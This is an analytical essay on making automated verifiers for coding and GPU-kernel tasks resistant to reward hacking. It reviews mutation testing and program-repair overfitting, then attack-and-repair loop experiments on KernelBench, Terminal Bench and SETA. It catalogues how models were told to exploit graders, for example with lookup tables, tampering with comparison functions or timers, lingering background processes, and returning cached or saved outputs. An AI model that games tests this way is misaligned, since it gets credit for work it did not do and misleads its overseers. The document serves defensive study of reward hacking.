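Software testers have long relied on an explicit guess about where programs go wrong. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each changed copy, called a mutant. If a mutant passes, the tests have a gap, and the programmer adds a test that catches it. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) names two hypotheses that justify this procedure. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write correct or nearly correct code, with few and simple faults. The coupling hypothesis is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch a large percentage of complex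 ones. The coupling hypothesis goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which claimed it only for "many cases".

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues need the first hypothesis because they want to infer from a program's correct results on finitely many inputs that it is correct on all of them. This does not follow in general, as the argument from x\* shows, so they add the premise that the program is not "pathological". They mean that its author was a competent programmer who understood the task well, so that a wrong program is at least close to a right one.

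For ordinary code, *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several rigorous studies that support the coupling effect, but calls the evidence on competent programmers inconclusive. Coupling matters more in practice. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out that mutants are simpler than real faults, so catching them is worthwhile only if they are coupled to real faults.

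All of this concerns people who were trying to write correct programs, whereas an attacker is instructed not to. Its lookup table for the list task is wrong on nearly every list outside the table, and it isn't a sorting function with a small mistake. Budd and colleagues would call such a program pathological.

Coupling also fails here. Even if the verifier's fixed examples catch every small mutant of the reference solution, a lookup table of those examples still passes, although it is wrong on almost every other input. The coupling hypothesis is plausible for accidental faults because a large one will probably change some tested output, but a search for passing programs selects the faults that leave the tested outputs unchanged. Unpredictable inputs partly restore coupling, since a lookup table fails almost as soon as it is tested on random lists. They don't stop an exploit like the one in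 the Astropy task, which tampered with the comparison function and resembles no mutant of the reference solution.

A model in training falls somewhere in between. Much of its wrong code comes from honest attempts, and the two hypotheses seem reasonable for that code. The pandas patch that ignored an argument was close to correct and resembles a mutant. But training rewards only the submissions that pass the tests. Suppose a model makes 1,000 wrong submissions, of which 990 contain honest mistakes and 10 are exploits, and the tests catch 99% of the mistakes and none of the exploits. About 10 of each then pass. Exploits make up 1% of the wrong submissions but half of the rewarded ones, and training will raise their share further. A verifier can therefore do very well on mutants and still reward mostly exploits later in training.

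The attack-and-repair loop is like mutation testing with exploits in place of mutants. Zeng and colleagues compare it with Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener, in which a language model writes mutants that the existing tests miss, then writes tests that the mutants fail and the original program passes. The loop replaces a guess about what mistakes programmers make with a guess about what attackers do. This is the better guess for programs optimised to pass the tests, but its accuracy depends on how closely later models' attacks resemble those of the loop's attacker.

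### Patch overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers were dealing with programs optimised to pass tests well before language models wrote much code. In automated program repair, a tool searches for changes to a faulty program that make all its tests pass. The tests guide the search, so behaviour they don't check can still be wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) defines an overfitting patch as one that passes all the developers' tests but is not a good general solution to the bug. It credits Smith and colleagues (2015) with pointing out that such patches can fail held-out tests, which the search never used.

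According to the same paper, Qi and colleagues (2015) found overfitting rates between 92% and 98% in three repair techniques. Le and colleagues (2018) measured 73% to 81% on two collections of faulty C programs. These figures describe the search tools of that time, and language models may well do much better. Still, they show that passing the tests can be very weak evidence of a correct repair when the tests alone guide the search.

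Adding more tests was a less effective remedy than one might expect. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried generated tests on 224 Java bugs. The tests often changed which patch the tool produced, but they were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, 2018) explains part of the difficulty by separating two kinds of overfitting. A patch may break something that used to work, or it may fix the bug only in part. Generated tests reduced the first kind but had very little effect on the second.

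Yu attributes this to the oracle problem, which is that a generated input is useless without the correct output. The old program can supply that output for behaviour that already worked, but it is wrong on inputs affected by the bug, and no correct program exists yet.

Hardening has an advantage over program repair because each task comes with a reference solution. The fixer can run that solution on any new input and record the result, so adding tests should help more than it did in program repair. The advantage is smaller when correct solutions can produce different outputs, as with many command-line tasks.

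### Estimating overfitting with held-out attacks

A repaired verifier can overfit to the loop's attacks just as a patch can overfit to its tests. When the loop stops early, its own attacker has a success rate of zero in the final round because that is the condition for stopping. Freezing the verifier and measuring how often new attacks succeed gives an estimate of the overfitting.

A simple model shows what this rate depends on. Suppose exploits rest on separate weaknesses. On each attempt, the loop's attacker tries weakness i with probability wᵢ, and the held-out attacker tries it with probability vᵢ. Assume too that an attack on an open weakness always succeeds, and that the fixer then repairs it completely. After n attacks in the loop, weakness i is still open with probability (1 − wᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected success rate of a held-out attack is

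Σ vᵢ (1 − wᵢ)ⁿ.

If the loop's attacker tries a weakness 1% of the time, the weakness has a 64% chance of still being open after 45 attacks (15 rounds of three). If a stronger attacker tries it half the time, this weakness alone adds 32 percentage points to that attacker's expected success rate. If reading the verifier's code raises the loop attacker's rate from 1% to 10%, the chance that the weakness stays open falls below 1%, which is the argument for giving that attacker the code. If the loop's attacker never tries the weakness (wᵢ = 0), no number of rounds will help.

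In real loops, repairs are often incomplete, which makes the true rate higher than the model predicts. But an attacker whose usual exploit no longer works will try others, so the loop may find rare weaknesses sooner than predicted.

The choice of held-out attacks affects the estimate considerably. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had a stronger model carry them out, which gave 133 attacks. They generated these attacks once and scored them against every saved version of the verifier. This makes the versions easy to compare, but the attacks aren't adapted to later defences, so the result probably understates what a live attacker could do.

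Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks against each version they evaluated, some with hints about known exploits. On Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, attackers with hints succeeded less often than attackers without them once the team had moved grading into a fresh sandbox. This was true for all three models tested. The hints described kinds of tampering that the sandbox had mostly stopped, and they may have distracted the attackers from what still worked. A low success rate with old hints is therefore weak evidence of a strong verifier. For KernelBench, the team took its hints from exploits found in its own preliminary hardening runs, which makes those attacks less independent of the repairs than attacks based on outside reports.

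Held-out attacks also miss any exploit that both attackers overlook. Zhong and colleagues see an advantage in this overlap, because a loop attacker from the same generation as the model in training is unlikely to overlook exploits that the model would find. That is a fair argument for hardening tests against the current model, but it also means that testing with a similar attacker reveals little about later models. Zhong and colleagues note that some of the exploits on their lists were found by people and required creative leaps that agents currently miss.

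The measured rate is also limited because it averages over the mix of attacks the held-out attacker happens to try. A model in training will not keep to that mix, because rewards shift its attempts towards whatever works. If a 1% success rate comes from a single exploit that works every time, the model may end up using it in most of its attempts. It therefore helps to record which weaknesses the successful attacks used as well as how often they succeeded. Once the fixer has repaired those weaknesses, the attacks no longer count as held out, and the next estimate needs new ones.

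Held-out attacks cannot detect false rejects. Detecting them requires fresh honest solutions, and the earlier bound applies to these too. If a repaired verifier accepts all n independent correct solutions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-reject rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The loop uses a single fresh solver to approve a repair, so n = 1 and the bound is 95%. Stored solutions add some evidence, but less than the same number of fresh ones would, because the fixer has seen some of them.

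## Controlled experiments: the June 2026 loop on GPU-kernel and terminal tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested their finished verifiers with fresh attacks and fresh honest solutions, so their results show both missed attacks and wrongly rejected solutions. The repairs stopped every held-out attack on KernelBench but only some of those on Terminal Bench. On both benchmarks, the repairs also made the verifiers reject more honest work. Before running the loop, the team audited existing tasks to count how many needed repair.

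### How many tasks are hackable

The audit covered 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections: the original Terminal Bench, Terminal Bench 2.0, Terminal Bench Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked them without seeing the verifiers' code. A total of 4,848 attempts earned full reward, and a judge model classified 75% of these as exploits. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a supposed exploit and found no false alarms. They counted 323 hackable tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0.

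*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that came out of the audit. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid honest work but still solved the task legitimately in 1,027 attempts, almost as many as its 1,119 exploits, which shows why the audit needed a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it legitimately in only 38. Of the 3,632 exploits, 2,243 relied on thin checks, passing the tests without implementing any real logic, and 428 replaced or altered system programs or libraries.

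The team has published three different counts of hackable tasks:

| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable | In SETA | Outside SETA | In Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The two totals in the first column differ because the June total counts 108 tasks twice. Bercovich and colleagues list these tasks as appearing in two collections. The 323 hackable tasks don't include duplicates, so the June rate should be 17%.

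The jump from 323 to 409 hackable tasks is harder to understand, because all three papers report 3,632 exploits by the same three models, and the June and October papers describe the audit in nearly the same words. The October paper's 86 additional hackable tasks are all outside SETA, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference in their account of the audit. Double counting can't be the reason, because even with duplicates the April dataset has only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA. The share of Terminal Bench 2.0 tasks counted as hackable is 15% or 53%, depending on the paper.

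The June count of hackable tasks is probably too low. Zhong and colleagues later ran experiments on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, 28 of which their audit had found hackable. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone exploited about 36 of the 77 original verifiers with three attempts per task, after a judge had removed the honest solutions. The audit and the experiments may have used different standards for what counts as an exploit. The audited version is also no longer the latest. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Terminal Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

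### Weak attackers in the loop, stronger ones outside

In both experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the loop's attacker and fixer. The held-out attackers were stronger models: Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on KernelBench only. Unlike the loop's attacker, they could not read the verifier. The experiments therefore test whether being able to read the verifier can make up for using a weaker model.

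Some held-out attacks were *hinted*, meaning the attacker received a description of a published exploit and had to make it work. In the *unhinted* attacks, it received only the task and the goal of earning the reward dishonestly.

On KernelBench, the team ran the loop on 100 tasks for about 24 hours but evaluated only one of them, the multiplication of two square matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 133 hinted attacks, 49 unhinted attacks and 49 honest solutions for that task. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported at least a twelvefold speed-up. This threshold was higher than the loop's tenfold one because a few submissions between the two had only reduced numerical precision, which is arguably legitimate.

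Zhong and colleagues scored the same submissions against every saved version of the verifier. They argue that this loses nothing, because a blind attacker with no feedback would have submitted the same kernels to any version. That seems right for a model under evaluation, but a model in training does get feedback, because its rewards depend on the version that scores it.

For Terminal Bench, the team started with 100 tasks and kept the 77 that a solver could pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight hinted attacks on each task (one for each of eight published exploits), three unhinted attacks and three honest attempts. The loop used a language model as the solver on Terminal Bench and the reference solution on KernelBench. The team estimates that all its hardening runs and evaluations cost about $5,000 in model fees.

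### KernelBench results by round

The table shows the share of attempts that each version of the verifier accepted. "Full loop" means the attacker could read the verifier and repairs were shared across tasks. The team loosened the relaxed versions after the run because the raw versions rejected too many correct solutions.

| Verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro: hinted | unhinted | honest | Claude Opus 4.7: hinted | unhinted | honest |
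|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Full loop, round 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Full loop, round 8, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, round 11, raw | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Full loop, final, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% | 11% | 2% | 90% |
| Full loop, round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% | 15% | 2% | 92% |
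| Full loop, rounds 8, 11 and final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Blind attacker, no sharing (stopped at round 2) | 52% | 20% | 98% | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Blind attacker, sharing (stopped at round 5) | 6% | 0% | 98% | 2% | 6% | 90% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, no sharing (stopped at round 8) | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The loop with a blind attacker and no sharing ended at round 2 because its attacker had failed three times in a row, so the task counted as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its unhinted attacks and 44% of its hinted ones, the same rates as against the original verifier. Three failures are weak evidence even about the attacker that failed, and here they did not predict how a different attacker would perform.

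If the team had tested the same verifier only with unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two rounds would have seemed much more effective, because that model's success rate fell from 76% to 20%. A plausible reason for the large drop is that the loop's attacker was also a Gemini model, so the repairs blocked the exploits that Gemini models tend to try. One run on one task can't establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to choose held-out attackers from more than one developer.

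In the full loop, by contrast, no held-out attack succeeded from round 8 onwards, but the loop's own attacker was still finding exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds (counting rounds in which the fixer only imported shared repairs). That attacker was the weaker model, but it could read the code. The attack on average pooling that slowed down the reference program, for example, was not on the list of published exploits.

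The 0% therefore means that these blind attackers failed, but it is weak evidence about attackers that know the code. When Zeng and colleagues let their held-out attackers read the hardened KernelBench verifiers in October, many of the attacks succeeded. Even for blind attackers, the figure is less precise than it looks. If the 133 hinted attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be about 2%. But they came from only 15 strategies, with about nine attempts at each, so they provide less evidence than 133 independent trials would.

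### The KernelBench repairs rejected correct solutions

The raw versions from round 8 onwards blocked every attack, but two of the three in the table also rejected every honest solution. The round-5 version was arguably worse, because it accepted 15% of Claude's hinted attacks but none of Claude's honest kernels.

Two repairs caused the damage. One blocked the usual way of compiling custom kernels, which the reference solution never uses. The other made the verifier start a new thread (a separate line of execution) for each timed run, to stop submissions from working in the background. Some of Claude's kernels open their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, and a connection opened in one thread fails in the next. Gemini's kernels mostly use the connection that the PyTorch library provides, which still worked.

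That difference explains why the round-11 verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude's. The task's fixer had temporarily narrowed the block on custom kernels at that point. A benign solve rate depends on the solver, just as an attack success rate depends on the attacker, so testing with Gemini alone would have made this verifier look nearly perfect.

After the run, the team gave Gemini 3 Flash the final verifier, a correct kernel that the verifier had rejected, and the resulting error, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the kernel pass. The model removed both repairs, and the team applied the same edit to the earlier versions. This raised the benign solve rate to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and no held-out attack got past the edited verifiers from round 8 onwards. Zhong and colleagues say in their introduction that the loop preserved the solver's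 pass rate on KernelBench, but this is true only of the edited verifiers.

Relaxing the round-5 verifier raised Gemini's success rate from 5% to 41% for hinted attacks and from 0% to 61% for unhinted ones. The two excessive repairs had been stopping most of those attacks, presumably because the more precise defences that later replaced them were not yet in place. The relaxed round-5 verifier is artificial, since the edit was designed for the final version. Still, the result shows that an attack success rate measured on an over-strict verifier may be worthless, because the same repair may be blocking both attacks and correct solutions, so the attacks have to be run again after every relaxation.

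The relaxation took only one call to the same weak model, which saw none of the hints used in the evaluation. This suggests that over-strict repairs can take little compute to fix once someone has found a correct solution that fails.

### One task out of a hundred

Zhong and colleagues evaluated a single task because all 100 start with the same grading program and differ only in the kernel they ask for. This reasoning is reasonable for exploits of the timer, which should work on every task. It is weaker for exploits that depend on the mathematics of the problem, as three of the 15 published strategies do. One of them returns a constant where the correct output is always close to zero. The task they evaluated, matrix multiplication, probably offers little scope for such exploits, so the evaluation provides little evidence about tasks that offer more.

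The finished verifiers may also differ, even though they began as copies. Each task has its own fixer, which decides how to merge the shared repairs. At round 11, the fixer for the matrix task narrowed a check that other tasks kept. A repair that is harmless for matrix multiplication might also block the natural solution to another task, and the results couldn't show this.

Each configuration in the table also comes from only one run. The full loop's hinted success rate of 0% is no real improvement on the 2% without sharing, a difference of two or three attacks out of 133. The gap between the blind loops, 52% without sharing and 6% with it, is harder to dismiss. But if the unshared loop's attacker had succeeded once more at round 2, that loop would have continued and might have ended with a much better verifier.

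### Terminal Bench

Every Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so the evaluation covered all 77 tasks. Unhinted attacks succeeded in 39.2% of attempts before hardening and 16.7% afterwards. The share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded fell from 55.8% to 30.3%. These figures count honest solutions as successes. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the success rate per attempt without the attempts that a judge considered legitimate. It fell from 31.5% to 12.7%, a similar relative reduction.

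The success rate of hinted attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. With eight attempts per task, at least one hinted attack succeeded on every task before hardening and on 92% of tasks afterwards. The most successful exploit left a background process running that interfered with the tests once they appeared. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards.

The hinted attacks were harder to stop partly because the tests ran in the agent's own container. All eight hints involve tampering with programs or processes that the grading relies on, and more thorough tests do little against this while they run in that container. Most of the exploits in the audit, by contrast, took advantage of missing checks, which a fixer can add. Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason. People found these eight exploits, and the loop's attacker rarely produces anything similar. Both explanations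 may be right. When Zeng and colleagues moved the grading into a separate sandbox, most hinted attacks stopped working before any repairs had been made.

The benign solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2% of attempts. The verifiers accepted 57% fewer unhinted attacks and 14% fewer honest solutions. The loss of honest solutions is much smaller than on KernelBench, which is some evidence that the solver helped, although the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

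The solver attempted each repaired task only once, so a repair that makes an honest solver fail half the time still has a 50% chance of passing this check. If the repair fails, the fixer can propose something similar in the next round. Small drops in the honest solve rate can therefore accumulate over several repairs, even though an honest solver passed after each one.

Zhong and colleagues treat the whole drop of 11 percentage points as legitimate solutions that the hardened verifiers reject. This happened at least sometimes, since the gradient check described earlier rejected legitimate solutions with a modified objective. But some of the lost solutions may be honest attempts with mistakes that the original tests missed, and rejecting those would be an improvement. The judge looked for dishonest solutions, so its results don't show how many honest ones were wrong. Finding out would require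 checking the rejected solutions against the instructions.

### What sharing repairs contributed

On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the shared repository. The final verifier for the matrix task contains parts of 15 of these changes, which came from fixers on 13 other tasks, and none of its defences came from the task's own fixer. The fixers on other tasks had put the reference and the submission in separate processes, protected the timer, and made the random seeds unpredictable.

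With a blind attacker, sharing cut Gemini's hinted success rate on KernelBench from 52% to 6%, and Claude's unhinted rate from 61% to 6%. With a verifier-aware attacker, sharing had almost nothing left to improve. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the shared repairs draw on attacks against many tasks, while the unshared verifier draws only on attacks against its own task. A fairer test would give the unshared loop as many attacks as the whole group had, though the main reason for sharing is to avoid running that many.

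Terminal Bench tasks have less in common. The team started the shared repository with a trivial task whose verifier had the usual setup code. The fixers could share repairs to that code but not to the checks specific to each task. The next table gives the proportion of attempts accepted in each configuration. The original figures differ slightly from those above because the team pooled three runs.

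| Terminal Bench verifier | Hinted attacks | Unhinted attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, sharing | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, no sharing | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Blind attacker, sharing | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |

When the loop's attacker could read the verifier, sharing stopped another 6 or 7 percentage points of each kind of attack, but the verifier also rejected nearly 8 percentage points more of the honest solutions. The version without sharing seems preferable if honest solutions are rare and valuable, and the shared version if the model in training is already prone to cheat.

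The loop with a blind attacker and shared repairs reduced unhinted attacks almost as much and kept nearly all the honest solutions. But hinted attacks became slightly more successful than they were against the original verifiers, with an increase of 7.8 percentage points after the judge had removed legitimate solutions (p = 0.002). Zhong and colleagues think that the repairs added more code that relies on the container's shell, which gave tampering attacks more to exploit. The loop's attacker never tried those attacks, so nothing prompted the fixer to protect the new code. This illustrates the theoretical point that a repair can make a verifier accept more exploits.

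### Tasks that the tests cannot repair

More rounds of attack and repair don't help with a task whose correct and incorrect solutions leave the same traces, such as overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need different evaluation infrastructure.

Their audit includes a related case that is easier to fix. One task required the agent to capture network traffic to identify the addresses a program was contacting. The attacker instead read the addresses in the program's source code, and the verifier checked only the list in the final report. An honest agent would have written the same list, so a stricter check of the report could not tell the two apart. But the fixer is allowed to edit the environment as well as the tests, so it could hide the source code or record whether the agent captured any traffic.

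Other exploits that look similar need only a better test. One task asked the agent to repair a script that copies disk images, and the attacker replaced the script with a link to the original file. The verifier compared the contents of the two files, which matched. Changing the copy and checking that the original stays the same would expose the link without restricting how a legitimate script makes its copy.

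## Controlled experiments: isolated grading and longer loops, October 2026

In the June experiments, the tests ran in the agent's own container, and most attacks that tampered with the container still worked after the repairs. In October, Zeng and colleagues moved the grading into a fresh sandbox before the loop began and raised the loop's limit from 10 rounds to 15. They attacked each verifier in its original form, after isolation, and after the loop. This shows how much of the improvement came from isolation and how much from the repairs.

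### The models and the tasks

Two of OpenAI's cheaper models hardened the verifiers. GPT-5.6 Luna worked on the command-line tasks from Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6 Terra worked on KernelBench. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as fast and affordable, Terra as balanced, and Sol as the flagship. At launch, Sol cost five times as much per token as Luna. The held-out attackers were Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zeng and colleagues call all three stronger than the models in the loop. Sol clearly is, but this is less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the least successful of the three against the original KernelBench verifiers.

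The team used 102 Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, 155 SETA tasks from Bercovich and colleagues' published dataset of known hackable tasks, and 53 KernelBench tasks that ran on the team's hardware and that Luna could solve. The Terminal Bench and SETA results therefore come from verifiers already known to be weak, so they don't show how common weak verifiers are. They also leave out tasks too hard for Luna. The loop keeps a repair only if a fresh solver passes, so it can't harden tasks that the solver can't solve.

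Each attacker had three attempts per task in each condition. As in June, some attacks were hinted and others were not, but hinted attackers now received all the hints at once and could choose among or combine them. In a third condition, attackers could read the verifier's code but received no hints. An attack counted only if it earned the target reward and Sol, acting as judge, confirmed that it was an exploit. Honest attempts were scored by the reward alone.

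### What isolation achieved and what the loop added

The table shows the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that the Terminal Bench verifiers accepted.

| Verifier | Honest | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
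| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation lowered the unhinted rate from 69.9% to 30.1%, and the loop lowered it further to 12.1%. Isolation accounted for about two thirds of the total drop in percentage points, but the relative reductions were almost equal, at about 57% for isolation and 60% for the loop.

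The balance between isolation and the loop is very different for the other attacks. The hinted rate fell by 90 points, and isolation accounts for 77 of them because all eight hints describe ways to tamper with programs the grading relies on. Against attackers that could read the code, isolation lowered the rate by only 3 points and the loop lowered it by 33. An attacker that knows what the tests check can often pass them with a hollow submission, without tampering with them.

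The other two benchmarks show how much the balance depends on the original weakness. Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of attempts that the original, isolated and fully hardened verifiers accepted, in that order.

| Benchmark and attacker | Honest | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA, Sol | 94.2 → 91.2 → 90.3 | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
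| SETA, Opus 5 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 → 92.5 → 84.5 | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |
| KernelBench, Sol | 95.6 → 98.7 → 96.9 | 85.5 → 0 → 0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
| KernelBench, Opus 5 | 98.7 → 100 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 → 92.5 → 90.6 | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |

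On KernelBench, isolation includes timing the kernel from outside the process that runs it. This stopped nearly all the unhinted attacks before the loop made any repairs. In June, fixers had to invent similar defences over many rounds, so it seems better to provide them from the start. The loop then added some resistance to attackers that could read the code, though Opus 5 still succeeded in 81% of its attempts with that access.

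Isolation helped less on SETA, whose tasks are generated automatically and often have thin tests. Zeng and colleagues examined the hardening of 11 SETA tasks. Early exploits passed with invented reports, "recovered" files that contained only the expected marker, or synthetic video frames. The fixers responded by running the submitted program or computing the expected answer independently. Later attacks targeted the grading itself, for instance by calling the function that computed the answer. The next repairs limited what submitted code could access. A better test that has to run the submission can therefore make tampering possible again.

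The honest solve rate fell by about 3 points on Terminal Bench and by 1 to 8 points on SETA between isolation and the end of the loop. As in June, some of the rejected solutions may really have been wrong, and this is quite likely where the original tests checked little.

The repairs did not clearly work better against models from the loop model's own family. On SETA, the loop cut unhinted success by 57% for Sol, 56% for Gemini and 44% for Opus 5, and only Sol is from the same family as Luna, the loop model.

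The KernelBench verifiers also stopped almost all hinted attacks, but the hints came from the team's own preliminary hardening runs, and the team kept the fixers' shared notes between runs. The fixers may therefore have read about the same exploits. The unhinted results don't have this weakness and are about equally good.

### Diminishing returns from further rounds

Zeng and colleagues conclude that allowing more rounds produces stronger defences. For Opus 5 with access to the code, the Terminal Bench rate fell at every checkpoint, but most of the drop came early.

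| Rounds completed | Attacks that succeeded | Fall since the previous row | Fall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | | |
| 2 | 76.8% | 19.3 points | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 72.9% | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 67.0% | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 15 | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |

The first two rounds produced 58% of the total fall. At the final pace of 0.8 points per round, halving the remaining rate would take another 40 rounds, and the pace would probably keep slowing. The later falls are also uncertain because they are small (3.9 points is 12 attempts out of 306) and the team ran fresh attacks at every checkpoint, so luck affects each row.

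The average improves more slowly in later rounds partly because fewer tasks remain in the loop. A task leaves once Luna's attacks have failed three times in a row, and its verifier then stays the same, even if Opus 5 can still exploit it. Raising the limit beyond 15 rounds would help only the tasks still in the loop, while the others would need a better attacker or more attempts per round.

Rounds after the fifth helped little against unhinted attacks. The last ten rounds lowered the rate from 13.1% to 12.1%, a difference of three attempts out of 306. A team that worries only about models that can't read the tests could stop after about five rounds.

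### Some verifiers held and the rest stayed almost fully open

After 15 rounds, attacks with the code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of tasks. If every task were equally exploitable and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.631)³ ≈ 95%.

The measured figure is far lower, so the successes must be concentrated on some of the tasks. Of the 306 attempts, 193 succeeded, and those successes came from 73 of the 102 tasks. On those 73 tasks, 88% of attempts succeeded, compared with 96% over all tasks before the loop. Only 26 attempts on the 73 tasks failed, so all three attempts succeeded on between 47 and 60 of them.

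The 63.1% average therefore describes a typical task poorly. The loop seems to have stopped this attacker on 29 tasks and barely slowed it on most of the others. Three failed attacks are weak evidence about any one of the 29 tasks, but as a group they clearly differ from the rest, because a task that Opus 5 could exploit 88% of the time would survive three attempts only 0.2% of the time.

SETA and KernelBench show the same pattern. With access to the code, Opus 5 exploited all 310 original verifiers across the three benchmarks, and only 56 of the hardened ones withstood its three attempts. When Opus 5 had neither the code nor any hints, 214 of the 310 hardened verifiers withstood it, compared with 15 of the originals.

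This concentration is useful because a developer can attack each finished verifier a few times and drop the tasks where an attack succeeds. Unhinted attacks by Opus 5 would remove 18 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and attacks with the code would remove 73. The remaining tasks would still need fresh attacks, since some would have survived by luck.

### One repair from a bank of attacks

Repeating the whole cycle is worthwhile only if it beats a simpler procedure. Zeng and colleagues tested a procedure that collects a bank of attacks on the isolated Terminal Bench verifier and then repairs it once. When Opus 5 attacked with access to the code, the resulting verifiers let through 83.3% of attacks if the repair had to pass the validation gates and 72.5% if it didn't. Verifiers from the full loop, which uses the gates, let through 63.1%.

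The lower rate without gates is not necessarily an advantage. When a gate rejects a repair, the verifier keeps its old weakness but still accepts honest work. The fairer comparison is between the two procedures that use gates, where the loop is 20 points better.

In the Astropy task, both procedures gave the verifier its own regression tests, but the single repair left those tests dependent on a comparison function that submitted code could alter. The loop's next attack exploited that dependence. Later repairs removed it, made the checks compute correctness independently, and required every test to run to the end. Opus 5 succeeded in all three of its attempts against the single repair and in none against the loop's final version. A larger bank of attacks might not have helped the single repair, because every attack in the bank targeted the unrepaired verifier.

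The loop also used more compute, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to credit the whole gap to iteration. The loop cost $1.45 per task in model fees, compared with $0.24 for the single repair, a figure that covers both the version with gates and the version without. Some evidence suggests that the extra spending doesn't explain the whole gap either. After only two rounds, the loop was down to 76.8%, already better than the single repair with gates. Two rounds would have cost about $0.19 if the loop's cost had been spread evenly over 15 rounds. This is only a rough argument, since many tasks never reach the later rounds and the early ones therefore probably cost more than that. A proper test would give both procedures the same budget.

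Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, found something similar with a different kind of grading. They repaired rubrics, which are lists of criteria that one model writes and another uses to score open-ended answers, mainly to medical questions. After the first round of repair, a new attack found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Their standard makes it easier for an attack to succeed, because a deliberately useless answer counts as an exploit unless an honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. The result is still independent evidence that one repair is often not enough.

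### Five repairs to one kernel task

The KernelBench task about computing means went through five accepted repairs, each prompted by a different exploit.

1. The attacker overwrote saved copies of the correct outputs. The fixer reduced the list of transferred files to the solution file alone.
2. The attacker read the saved outputs and returned them as its answers. The fixer changed the order of events so that the submission ran before the reference solution had produced any outputs.
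3. The attacker changed the reference program while its own code was running. The fixer moved the reference to a protected location and ran the submission as a user with few permissions, in a separate directory.
4. The attacker computed correct answers during the correctness check and returned cheap, wrong ones while the clock was running. The fixer checked the output of every timed run.
5. The attacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer supplied a new input for every run.

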